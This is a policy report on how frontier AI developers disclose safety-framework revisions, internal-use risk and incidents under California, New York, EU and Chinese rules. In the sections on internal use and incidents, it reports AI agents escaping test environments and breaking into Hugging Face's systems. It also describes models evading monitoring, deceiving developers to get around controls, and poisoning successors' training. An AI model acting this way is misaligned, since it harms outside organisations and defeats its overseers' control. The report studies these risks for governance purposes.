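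It is often unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology when it announced version 3.0 of its policy. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them is not strong evidence that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. When it has been unsure whether a model crossed a threshold, the company has applied the stricter safeguards.

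SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of a developer's internal use of its models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires more of its signatories, who must justify their risk tiers, outline the safeguards for each tier, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far. The AI Office can later compare that estimate with what happened.

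Like Anthropic, OpenAI (2026) has a separate compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May. OpenAI says that its better-known policy, the Preparedness Framework, includes practices beyond current legal requirements, so a regulator may not be able to enforce every promise in it.

### What developers must disclose about a revision

In California, a large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification," it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The California Legislature did not define "material modification" or require developers to list what they changed. A company that altered a dozen commitments could publish the new text with a few paragraphs justifying the revision and leave readers to find the differences.

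The EU Code requires a changelog that describes how and why the framework changed, with a version number and date. Signatories must give the AI Office unredacted access to an update within five business days of approving it internally. They must also reassess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if, for example, a serious incident or near miss suggests it is inadequate. The reassessment covers any times the company did not follow its framework, and why.

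Anthropic published a similar review voluntarily in October 2024. It disclosed, among other lapses, that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. Its new policy extended the interval to six months, which Anthropic said would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. That may well be true, but the change also shows that a company can respond to a breach by relaxing the rule it broke.

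The public is entitled to less information than the AI Office. Under the Code's transparency measure, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories need to publish only a summary of their frameworks and any updates, and only where systemic risk makes it necessary. The same limits apply to Model Reports. The "similarly safe or safer" exemption applies to a framework only if all of the company's models qualify.

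### Measuring silent revision

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how much a reader can learn about a revision to a safety framework from the developer's own account of it. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, along with their changelogs, marked-up copies and announcements. Seven of the developers had issued at least two labeled versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them.

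In this study, a commitment is any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, whether worded as strongly as "must" or as weakly as "may." Zhu looked for each commitment's counterpart in the next version, recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it, and put new commitments in a separate category. A change was material if it affected a commitment's scope, its threshold, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. For example, replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording a sentence at the same strength is not.

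Zhu then gave each material change one of three labels:

- **Announced (A):** the developer's account would tell a reader that this commitment changed, and in which direction.
- **Partially announced (P):** the account mentions the commitment or its general subject, but not the direction or substance of the change.
- **Silent (S):** the account does not identify the change at all.

With M as the total number of material changes (A + P + S), the two silent revision rates are:

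Strict rate = (S + P) / M

Lenient rate = S / M

Suppose the developer of a hypothetical model, Alder 2, revises its safety framework and announces, "We now run biological tests twice as often, and we have updated our security requirements." A reader who compares the two versions of the framework finds five material changes.

| Change | Direction | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Biological tests every three months, not six | Stronger | Announced |
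| Outside security testing "may" happen, not "will" | Weaker | Partially announced |
| Encryption for all copies of the model, not just some | Stronger | Partially announced |
| Limit on the virology test raised from 60% to 70% | Weaker | Silent |
| Promise to publish biology, cybersecurity and autonomy results removed | Weaker | Silent |

The strict rate is (2 + 2) / 5, or 80%, and the lenient rate is 2 / 5, or 40%. But someone could reasonably count the last row as three promises, one for each subject. That would make seven changes, four of them silent, and raise the rates to 86% and 57% for the same revision.

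### How much went unannounced

Developers had published some account of the revision for eight of the twelve pairs. Those pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 64% were silent by the strict measure and 30% by the lenient one. The 34% that were silent only by the strict measure were partially announced. For example, Microsoft changed how often it discusses improvements to its framework from every six months to at least every twelve. In its changelog, it mentioned "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations," but not that the discussions could become half as frequent.

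The rates depend on how finely one divides the text, as in the invented example. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of individual commitments, and treated a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

Zhu also found that 75% of material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Developers openly disclosed some of these changes but not others. Meta stated in its changelog that its response to a "high" risk had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations." OpenAI had promised in 2023 to keep enabling research and government access so that outside testing could go deeper. The next version of its framework left outside evaluation to the company's discretion, and OpenAI did not mention this in any of the twelve items in its changelog.

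The 75% figure leaves out 173 newly added commitments, so it doesn't measure how much frameworks weakened as a whole. If every addition counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up about 48% of all material changes. Zhu also counted changes that weakened a commitment in some ways and strengthened it in others as weakenings, and without those cases the 75% falls to 70%. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that developers mostly weakened the existing commitments they changed, while also adding new ones.

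By the strict measure, developers were silent about 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. Most of this gap comes from vague announcements. By the lenient measure, the figures are 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers were therefore about as likely to omit a strengthening entirely as a weakening, but when they mentioned a weakening, they were more often vague about it. The gap on the strict measure appeared in seven of the eight pairs, though some pairs contained very few strengthenings (OpenAI's had two). Zhu does not infer that developers meant to conceal weakenings, since the people who write changelogs may be most enthusiastic about the new measures.

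### Redlines, changelogs and announcements

The seven developers that revised their frameworks produced 19 pairs of consecutive versions, including seven that Zhu did not trace for the main results. The developers accounted for the changes in four ways.

| Form of account | What a reader gets | Pairs | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redline | A copy with every edit marked | 5 | 0%, by definition | 0%, by definition |
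| Itemized changelog | A list of individual changes | 6 | 61% (five pairs traced) | 29% |
| Narrative | Prose, usually an announcement | 4 | 70% (three pairs traced) | 32% |
| None | Only the new text | 4 | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The difference between changelogs and narratives is small enough to be due to chance. The strict rate was more closely related to the number of separate items a developer listed than to the length of its account, although eight pairs are too few to measure either relationship well. Google DeepMind explained its latest revision in 358 words and had the lowest strict rate, 48%. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long and had a strict rate of 67%.

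Much of that account dealt with one very large change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced the promise to pause training with a narrower one, which applies when Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors. The company explained that some planned safeguards might be impossible without collective action. The account covered that decision and the reasons for it, but omitted that Anthropic had also dropped its commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

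Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest. To see what a redline adds, Zhu separately traced the next update, version 3.1. Anthropic described two minor clarifications that did not "significantly change the substance of the policy," plus smaller edits for style and clarity. Zhu found four weakened commitments and one new one. The redline showed all five changes, but for anyone who read only the prose description, two were silent by the strict measure. Zhu's test for a material change is easy to meet, so both Anthropic's account and Zhu's may be fair.

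Items in the same changelog can differ in how clearly they explain a change. In its July 2026 entry for version 3.4 of its safety framework, Anthropic gave both the old and new rules for sharing unredacted Risk Reports: it previously had to share them with all regular-clearance staff, and now has to share them with at least 200 employees. In another item, Anthropic said it had revised its threshold for automated research "to better track the threat model of concern," but did not say whether the threshold is now easier or harder to reach.

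Elon Musk's company xAI published no account of any of the four revisions to its safety framework. In the latest, from June 2026, it removed a numerical limit on how often its models could give dishonest answers in a test and substituted general criteria for acceptable risk. SB 53 was already in force, so if the law covers xAI and the revision was material, the company had to publish a justification, but Zhu found none.

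Even a good changelog is hard to check without the old text. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework has an itemized changelog covering four versions, but when Zhu collected the documents, the first three were no longer on the hosting site. Companies have also replaced files without changing the version number. In March 2025, Meta removed the words "match or" from the scope of its framework, so the framework no longer covered models that only equaled the most capable ones.

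### How reliable the figures are

A Claude model did the first round of coding. Zhu was the only human to review it, and had also written the coding rules and had a hypothesis at stake. Zhu reread 244 of the 710 rows individually and later re-examined 249 where repeated model runs had disagreed with the codes. All the independent checks also used Claude models, and Claude's developer is one of the companies in the study. Zhu published the data, so other researchers can repeat the coding with human coders.

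The models' labels agreed well on whether a change was material, but less well on whether the developer had announced it. Two further models scored 0.59 and 0.60 against Zhu's labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Most disagreements were over whether a change was "announced" or "partially announced."

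The strict rate barely moved during the re-examination, from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% as Zhu relabeled many silent changes as partially announced. The finding that accounts leave out the direction or substance of most changes is therefore more reliable than any exact figure for the share they omit entirely. No comparable figure exists for other industries' safety policies, so nobody knows whether 64% is unusually high.

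The study offers little evidence about whether SB 53 has helped. The strict rate was 60% for the three pairs completed before the law took effect and 67% for the five completed afterward. The later group includes version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which the company calls voluntary, so the justification requirement may not have applied to every document in that group.

### Should developers have to list every change?

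Zhu proposes an "enumeration duty", under which a developer would have to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. This would help auditors as well as the public. An auditor who reads only the current framework will mistake any loosened commitment for the original, and a grade given to an earlier version may no longer apply.

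The main argument for leaving developers more freedom is that they must be able to adapt quickly. In August 2026, after one of its unreleased models breached Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI tightened its monitoring and security before changing its framework. It was rewriting the framework, which mostly dates from 2023, because models were reaching its thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A rule that made such frameworks hard to change could hold a company to outdated tests, or discourage it from adding safeguards it might later want to replace.

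Requiring a company to list its changes would not have this effect, because the company would not need permission or have to delay a revision. It could revise its framework first, then publish the list with the justification that SB 53 already requires within 30 days. The people who drafted the revision should know most of what they changed, and software can produce a redline in seconds.

A redline is enough to report a short update, but after a complete rewrite like version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, it would mark almost everything, and a list of changes would be more useful. Developers and critics may disagree about whether a change strengthens or weakens a commitment, since 54 of the changes Zhu traced did both in different respects. Printing the old and new wording side by side would let readers judge for themselves.

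A more serious risk is that companies would make vaguer promises to avoid having to announce later that they had weakened them. Google DeepMind's framework once gave twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example of a "substantial" acceleration of AI progress, but the next version removed that figure while still using the word "substantial". A duty to list changes would have exposed that edit, but a company that had never included a figure would have had no such change to list.

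The duty seems worth the modest burden it imposes, though regulators could get part of the benefit without it. The AI Office already receives each update in full and could compare the versions itself. California could require developers to keep old versions of their frameworks online, which SB 53 does not do.

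## Periodic filings with regulators and international bodies

To learn about risks between model releases, governments have asked developers to report on a schedule or on request. Most of these filings are confidential, so the public depends on officials to read them closely.

### The federal survey that never began

President Biden made the first attempt to require such reports in the United States in October 2023, with Executive Order 14110. Under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry, the order directed the Commerce Department to require regular reports from companies that were developing, or planned to develop, very large models. The companies would describe their training plans, how they protected model weights from theft, and what happened when testers tried to make the models behave dangerously. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations,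 which state laws later adopted, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

The order also covered computing clusters able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. At that rate, a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days. Officials could therefore have found a company training a covered model through either the model or the hardware.

In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would require companies to tell it each quarter if they were training a covered model or acquiring a covered cluster, or planned to do so within six months. The Bureau would then send them questions to answer within 30 days. It had already run a pilot survey, but it never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

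State laws have since revived some of this reporting, but not the federal proposal's six-month forecast, which would have given officials notice of a large training run before it started. California's scheduled filing covers models that a developer is already using.

### California's summaries of risk from internal use

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must assess catastrophic risk from its own use of its models and send summaries to the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Employees can give a model access to systems that no customer can reach, including the code that trains the next model. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that a misaligned or compromised model with such access could manipulate safety research, insert security flaws into code or poison its successor's training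 data.

Developers submit the summaries through a secure portal, which also accepts reports of critical safety incidents. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the portal's web page, quotes the statute as requiring a summary every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies in writing.

That wording gives the developer considerable control over timing. Suppose a company chooses to report at the end of June and December, and on January 10 it starts using a new model, Alder 3, to work on its training code. Cal OES might not receive a summary that mentions Alder 3 until almost six months later. The agency could object that the schedule is unreasonable, but the provision has no test for what is reasonable. It also requires a summary of "any assessment" without specifying how often the company must conduct one.

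It is also unclear how widely internal-use summaries can be shared within government. According to the statute's text on the legal database Counsel Stack, Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The provision does not mention internal-use summaries, so lawmakers who wanted to regulate automated AI research might have to do so without the filings that describe it best.

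Cal OES itself can at least compare a developer's earlier reports with its incident reports, because the incident form must record whether an incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model. If a developer reported in March that its monitoring was adequate, and in April that an internal model had evaded that monitoring, Cal OES would have both documents, but SB 53 does not require anyone to compare them.

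New York will have a similar filing. Charnock and colleagues note that the RAISE Act requires confidential summaries of internal-use risk every quarter.

### What a useful summary would contain

SB 53 does not specify what information a summary should include about internal use. Charnock and colleagues propose 15 questions about a model's capabilities, how the company uses it, its safeguards and its governance. They would prioritize four that they think offer large benefits with little burden on companies. The table gives invented answers to those four to show how much the wording matters.

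| Priority question | Answer of little use | Answer that officials could follow up |
|---|---|---|
| Which worrying behaviors does the company monitor, and how will it respond? | "We monitor for misuse and respond appropriately." | "We flag attempts to disable logging. A confirmed case suspends the model's access to training code." |
| How do the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones? | "Our internal models are more advanced." | "Alder 3, build 3.0.2, completes 70% of our network-intrusion tests. Alder 2 completes 35%." |
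| Which safeguards apply? | "We use industry-leading safeguards." | "A second model reviews every action. In our February test, it missed 12 of 100 planted violations." |
| What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how? | "Humans remain in the loop." | "Engineers read 40% of changes line by line. Automated tests check the rest." |

The last question may become the most informative over time. A hidden flaw in a training pipeline, the sequence of code and data that produces a model, could affect every later version. If the company makes 1,000 changes in a quarter and engineers read 40% of them, 600 go in without an expert reading them. A single figure is hard to interpret, but if the share engineers read fell from 80% to 40% over a year, officials would know that the company was handing over more of its research to AI, even if it rated the risk as low in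 every summary.

Charnock and colleagues also list questions about how long models work without human direction, from seconds to days, roughly how many employees can use them, and what share of the company's internal computing goes to them. They define an internally deployed model by the work it does, so a model that customers can buy still counts if it also helps build its successor. This definition fits SB 53, which refers to internal use of a developer's frontier models and does not limit the duty to unreleased ones.

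Some answers would be sensitive. If a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, competitors might speed up their own. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing only a general summary and giving the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They also suggest that companies report scores on public benchmarks relevant to AI research, such as RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, though they concede that the best models may be near the maximum score. A flat score could then mean that the test was too easy to show any improvement.

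They recommend a report after any significant change in internal use, or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Giving Alder 3 access to training code would then require a report soon after January 10 instead of in June. But the company would decide which changes were significant, and frequent reports might be rushed. Charnock and colleagues cite a proposal to match a report's depth to the change in risk since the last one. After a quarter with little change, the company might only need to confirm briefly that the earlier safety argument still holds.

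Even a detailed summary would be hard to verify without access to the models and the systems around them. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because SB 53 makes them publish a framework describing how they handle internal risk, and regulators can hold them to that record later. This seems too optimistic about the summaries, since the public can read the framework but not the summaries. Even an honest summary could be wrong. David Rein of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities, so a summary written before his test could have overstated how well the monitoring worked.

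### New York's ownership and contact filings

New York will also require a filing about the company itself. From January 1, 2027, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law) bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The developer files the statement with the new office in the Department of Financial Services and pays a share of that office's running costs.

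The statement must give every name under which the company does business, its main address, its offices in New York, and three contacts in order of priority. The first contact must handle inquiries from the office and other government bodies. An official trying to stop a dangerous model outside business hours would need this information. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information changes materially.

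The ownership disclosure rules depend on whether the company is listed on a stock exchange. Suppose a private developer has a founder with 30% of the company, an investor with 8% and a fund with 3%. It must name the founder and the investor, along with anyone else who held at least 5% during the previous five years. If the company lists, the threshold rises to 50%, and it would not have to name any of the three. Federal securities rules separately require shareholders with more than 5% of a listed company to identify themselves, so the state may lose little information by setting the higher threshold.

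The office's public list of filers will leave out contact details. The statement helps identify which company is answerable for a model, which is one part of traceability, but the company does not have to name its models or describe their risks in it.

### From dialogue to formal requests in the EU

The European Union has the closest remaining equivalent to the American six-month forecast. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a provider must inform the Commission once it knows that a model it is building will rank among the most advanced. The AI Office learns from these notifications which companies to supervise.

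The AI Office could not enforce the duties for the first year after they began in August 2025. During that year, it received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues," in which it asked how they assessed and reduced systemic risks and pressed them to improve. The Commission calls these dialogues its first tool of choice and planned to continue them, perhaps more intensively, after its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model to test it, require a company to reduce a risk, fine the company, or have a model withdrawn from the market.

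Dialogue lets officials ask follow-up questions, which they cannot do with a form. If a company writes that it protects its model weights, an official can ask who has access to them and when somebody last tested the protection. But people outside the Commission have no document to trace and cannot tell which practices changed as a result.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, under the title "Simple request for information." Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were less simple than their title suggests, and that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Mätzler describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. The AI Office now expects companies to have worked out whether the rules cover them and to have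 drafted the necessary documents.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, described the questions to Euractiv for *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. According to Euractiv, the Commission wanted to know:

- how developers protect their models, physically and digitally, from theft by people or by AI;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
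- what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. An outsider therefore could not infer much from learning that a company had received no request. The company might already have satisfied the AI Office, or the Office might have had other priorities.

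The Commission also asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with European copyright rules. It approached developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary must list the sources of the data, including public and private datasets, material collected from websites, user data and synthetic data. It must also cover certain aspects of data processing, such as the removal of illegal content. Euractiv reported that many companies had published only sketchy summaries or none.

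A missing training-data summary is easy to detect because the law requires developers to publish one. A novelist who can't find one can complain to the AI Office, which has opened a complaint tool. If a developer failed to send Cal OES an internal-use summary, no one outside that office would notice.

Companies must answer a formal request from the Commission. If a company does not, the Commission can send another, and after that the company risks a fine. Officials can use this process to get a more precise answer when the first is vague, although the exchange may take months.

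### The requests about the summer's incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their testing environments and broke into other organizations' systems, including Hugging Face's. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that by October 9 the European Commission was seeking information from both companies about the attacks. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. According to an account of the Euronews article in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had judged the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient.

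By late November, the Commission had asked both companies for further details on the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

These questions help trace a company's claims because they require specific answers. For example, "we have strengthened our safeguards" does not explain how a company's risk assessment changed after a particular incident. The Commission can compare the company's answer with its framework and its Model Report, which should describe how the company uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

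The legal basis is less secure because the AI Act exempts research activities, and both incidents happened during testing. On December 6, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, an interpretation that legal experts had questioned in October. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

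This dispute also affects future filings. If the exemption covers everything a company does with a model in testing, developers could decline to answer many questions about the period when they know least about what the model can do. A narrower reading would let the AI Office ask about the risk assessment that preceded the test, even if it could not regulate the research itself. The narrower reading fits the purpose of the law better, since a breach harms its victim just as much when the model is experimental. It is unclear whether the text supports that reading, but a formal case might settle the question.

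An investigation would not necessarily make the replies public. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the procedural rules the Commission has had for such cases since August 10, 2026. The rules cover access to the case file, written responses to preliminary findings and the protection of confidential information.

### China's filings and the G7 questionnaire

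China uses filings to control which services reach the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must complete a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilize people. The company submits a safety assessment with supporting material, such as its list of blocked keywords and test questions. The rules do not apply to models that a company uses only internally, which California's summaries do cover.

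A technical standard from February 2024 gave these assessments a common format. It called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, most of them concerning prohibited content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and individual rights. The company had to test the model on at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from the bank, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable.

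Chinese officials can therefore compare services on the same scale, though companies may write easier or harder questions. The public cannot, because the regulator publishes the names of services that have completed the process, 302 by the end of 2024, without their scores. As with New York's list, readers can confirm that a company filed but not what it told the government.

The Group of Seven (G7) has a voluntary questionnaire that has no pass mark and whose answers are public. It follows the code of conduct for advanced AI that the G7 adopted in 2023 through the Hiroshima Process. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the questionnaire and published the first answers, from 20 organizations, in April 2025. Participants included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, as well as telecommunications companies and much smaller firms.

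The questionnaire has seven sections, on subjects such as risk assessment, security, labeling AI-generated content and safety research. Every organization answers the same questions, so a reader can easily compare which subjects each one addresses. Comparing how well they handle a risk is much harder, because most answers are in free text and describe the whole organization instead of a particular model. For example, one company might write that it tests "all major releases" and another that it ran 40 tests last year, and a reader couldn't tell which one tests more. A developer of frontier models and a company that builds products on other firms' models may also mean different things by the same answer.

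The OECD does not check or grade the answers. They are most useful as a public record that a journalist can compare with a company's later conduct or its answers the next time it takes part. They would be more useful if each answer named the models it covered and linked to evidence.

### Whether confidential filings are franker

Confidentiality should, in principle, let a company report weaknesses that it could not safely publish. The developer of Alder 3 can tell Cal OES that its monitor missed 12 of 100 planted violations, and which kinds, without revealing those gaps to attackers. Charnock and colleagues cite a related concern from METR, that pressure to publish details of internal governance could discourage companies from examining their own practices closely.

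Unlike the findings of an evaluator who has promised to keep them private, a regulator's findings may lead to an investigation, so a company's lawyers will edit a confidential filing too. Charnock and colleagues accept that confidentiality cannot remove the risk that officials will find a company's practices inadequate, but they argue that companies still gain by finding problems early. That is probably true of a flaw that could cause a disaster, but a company may see less to gain from reporting a lapse it has already fixed.

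There is little evidence on which effect is stronger. In Europe, the Commission apparently learned enough from close contact with some developers that it did not send them a formal request. But it found the voluntary documents from OpenAI and Anthropic inadequate, and some companies did not answer its informal questions about copyright. These cases do not show whether companies are more candid in private, because they do not compare confidential and public accounts of the same facts.

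Officials could compare the confidential reports with the public ones. Suppose the developer of Alder 3 reports its monitor's 12 failures in a confidential summary in March, then describes the monitoring as "robust" in a public system card in June. An official with both documents could ask why the card omits the test. If officials found many such gaps, they would have good evidence that developers report more frankly in confidence and that the public versions leave out too much.

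The public has to rely on officials having the time and expertise to evaluate the filings. In *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues write that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. The AI Office can obtain access to a model and test it, but SB 53 creates no comparable procedure for Cal OES.

Both governments face calls for stricter oversight. Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. According to Uuk, they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. In California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for mandatory independent oversight and more transparency about automated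 AI research. If the state adopts them, an outside reviewer could check a company's internal-use summary against the systems it describes.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment of the risks of internal use, which METR published in 2026. Such an assessment gives the public an outside judgment without revealing all the sensitive evidence, but companies can decline to take part next time.

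Developers could also publish redacted versions of the quarterly summaries they already write for California, as Charnock and colleagues suggest. At a minimum, Cal OES could publish each filer's name, the filing date and the period covered. Outsiders could then see when a company missed a quarter without learning anything about its safeguards. The Legislature might have to authorize this first, because SB 53 tightly restricts access to the summaries.

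## Incident reports

In an incident report, a developer tells an authority what has already gone wrong, whereas a system card or quarterly summary describes what the developer expects of its models. Legal duties to file incident reports are new. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted them for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The three US state laws came later.

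These duties cover only events that meet a legal definition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation at a May 2026 NIST workshop, describes an incident report as a formal notice to a government body about a "qualifying" event. It contrasts this with information sharing, a continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and officials. The best-known AI incident of 2026 did not qualify for reporting in California, although OpenAI notified European authorities about it.

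### Who must report what, and how soon

| Regime | What counts | Who reports | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Frontier developers of any size | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious physical injury is imminent | Cal OES; for the 24-hour notice, the police or another suitable authority |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | Frontier developers | 72 hours | The new office in the Department of Financial Services |
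| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the Code | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Providers of those models | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days in the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident arising from the use of a high-risk system | Providers of those systems | 15 days at most, and sooner for deaths or disrupted infrastructure | National market surveillance authorities |
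| US federal process | Incidents involving a company's models | AI companies | "Immediately" | Federal officials, through a process still under design |

California's definition is the narrowest of these. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in its analysis of SB 53 for a hearing on September 11, 2025, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
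- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to elicit that behavior.

Lawmakers answered opponents' concerns by narrowing certain categories in earlier drafts "to those that actually result in harm," according to the committee. They made the last amendments on September 5, six days before the hearing, and the committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

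As a result, the theft of a frontier model's weights is not reportable until somebody gets hurt, and by then the developer may have no way to get the copy back. Requiring an injury makes sense if the reports are meant to record harm, but it makes them much less useful as warnings. Of the four categories, only deception can apply before anyone is harmed, and it has two other conditions.

The report can be very short. SB 53, as published on Counsel Stack, requires the state's form to cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. The required fields do not include the model's name or version, the evidence, or what the developer did next. A conscientious developer would probably include these in its statement, but a developer that left them out would still comply. A developer that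 learns more later may amend the report but does not have to.

The form also records when the incident happened but not when the developer discovered it. The 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so Cal OES cannot tell from the required fields alone whether a report is late.

Members of the public can use the same form, so a company whose systems an AI agent has broken into can report the break-in to the state even if the agent's developer does not. Cal OES must review every report from a developer but may choose whether to review those from the public.

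The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of models with systemic risk must report such incidents, along with possible corrective measures. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that the Commission has published a template for these reports and has made clear that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

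The Code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The deadline is longer for a death than for a breach, plausibly because a breach can spread while officials wait and it may take longer to establish that a model contributed to a death.

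The Code also requires much more information than California's form. Signatories must identify the model, describe the chain of events and their response, and analyze the root cause. An official could use a complete report to trace the incident to the model version and the corrective action, but could do so with California's form only if the developer volunteered the information.

Article 73 covers a different group of companies, the providers of high-risk systems such as software that decides which emergency patients to treat first. If a fault in that software contributed to a patient's death, its provider would have to notify a national market surveillance authority, not the AI Office. The Commission issued draft guidance on these reports, with its own template, in September 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*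 (2025). The law firm DLA Piper (2025) wrote that the Act leaves many terms in the definition of a serious incident vague or undefined, which businesses say makes it hard to design a compliance procedure.

### The Hugging Face breach under each definition

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when the models got out of the test environment and broke into some of Hugging Face's systems. Whether OpenAI had to report this depends on the reporting regime.

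California officials said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Three of the four categories clearly would not apply. Leaving a test environment is arguably a loss of control, but a breach of a company's servers counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The breach was also far below the scale of a catastrophic risk.

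The deception category is harder to rule out. The exception for evaluations might not apply, because OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack and presumably did not design the test to see whether they would leave the test environment. But the category also requires that the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI itself. Finding a way out of a test environment may involve no deception, and a developer that could not tell whether it did would have a reason not to report. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it.

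New York's law was not yet in force. If the state's new office interprets "critical safety incident" as California does, a similar breach would also fall outside New York's law, and its shorter reporting deadline would not apply.

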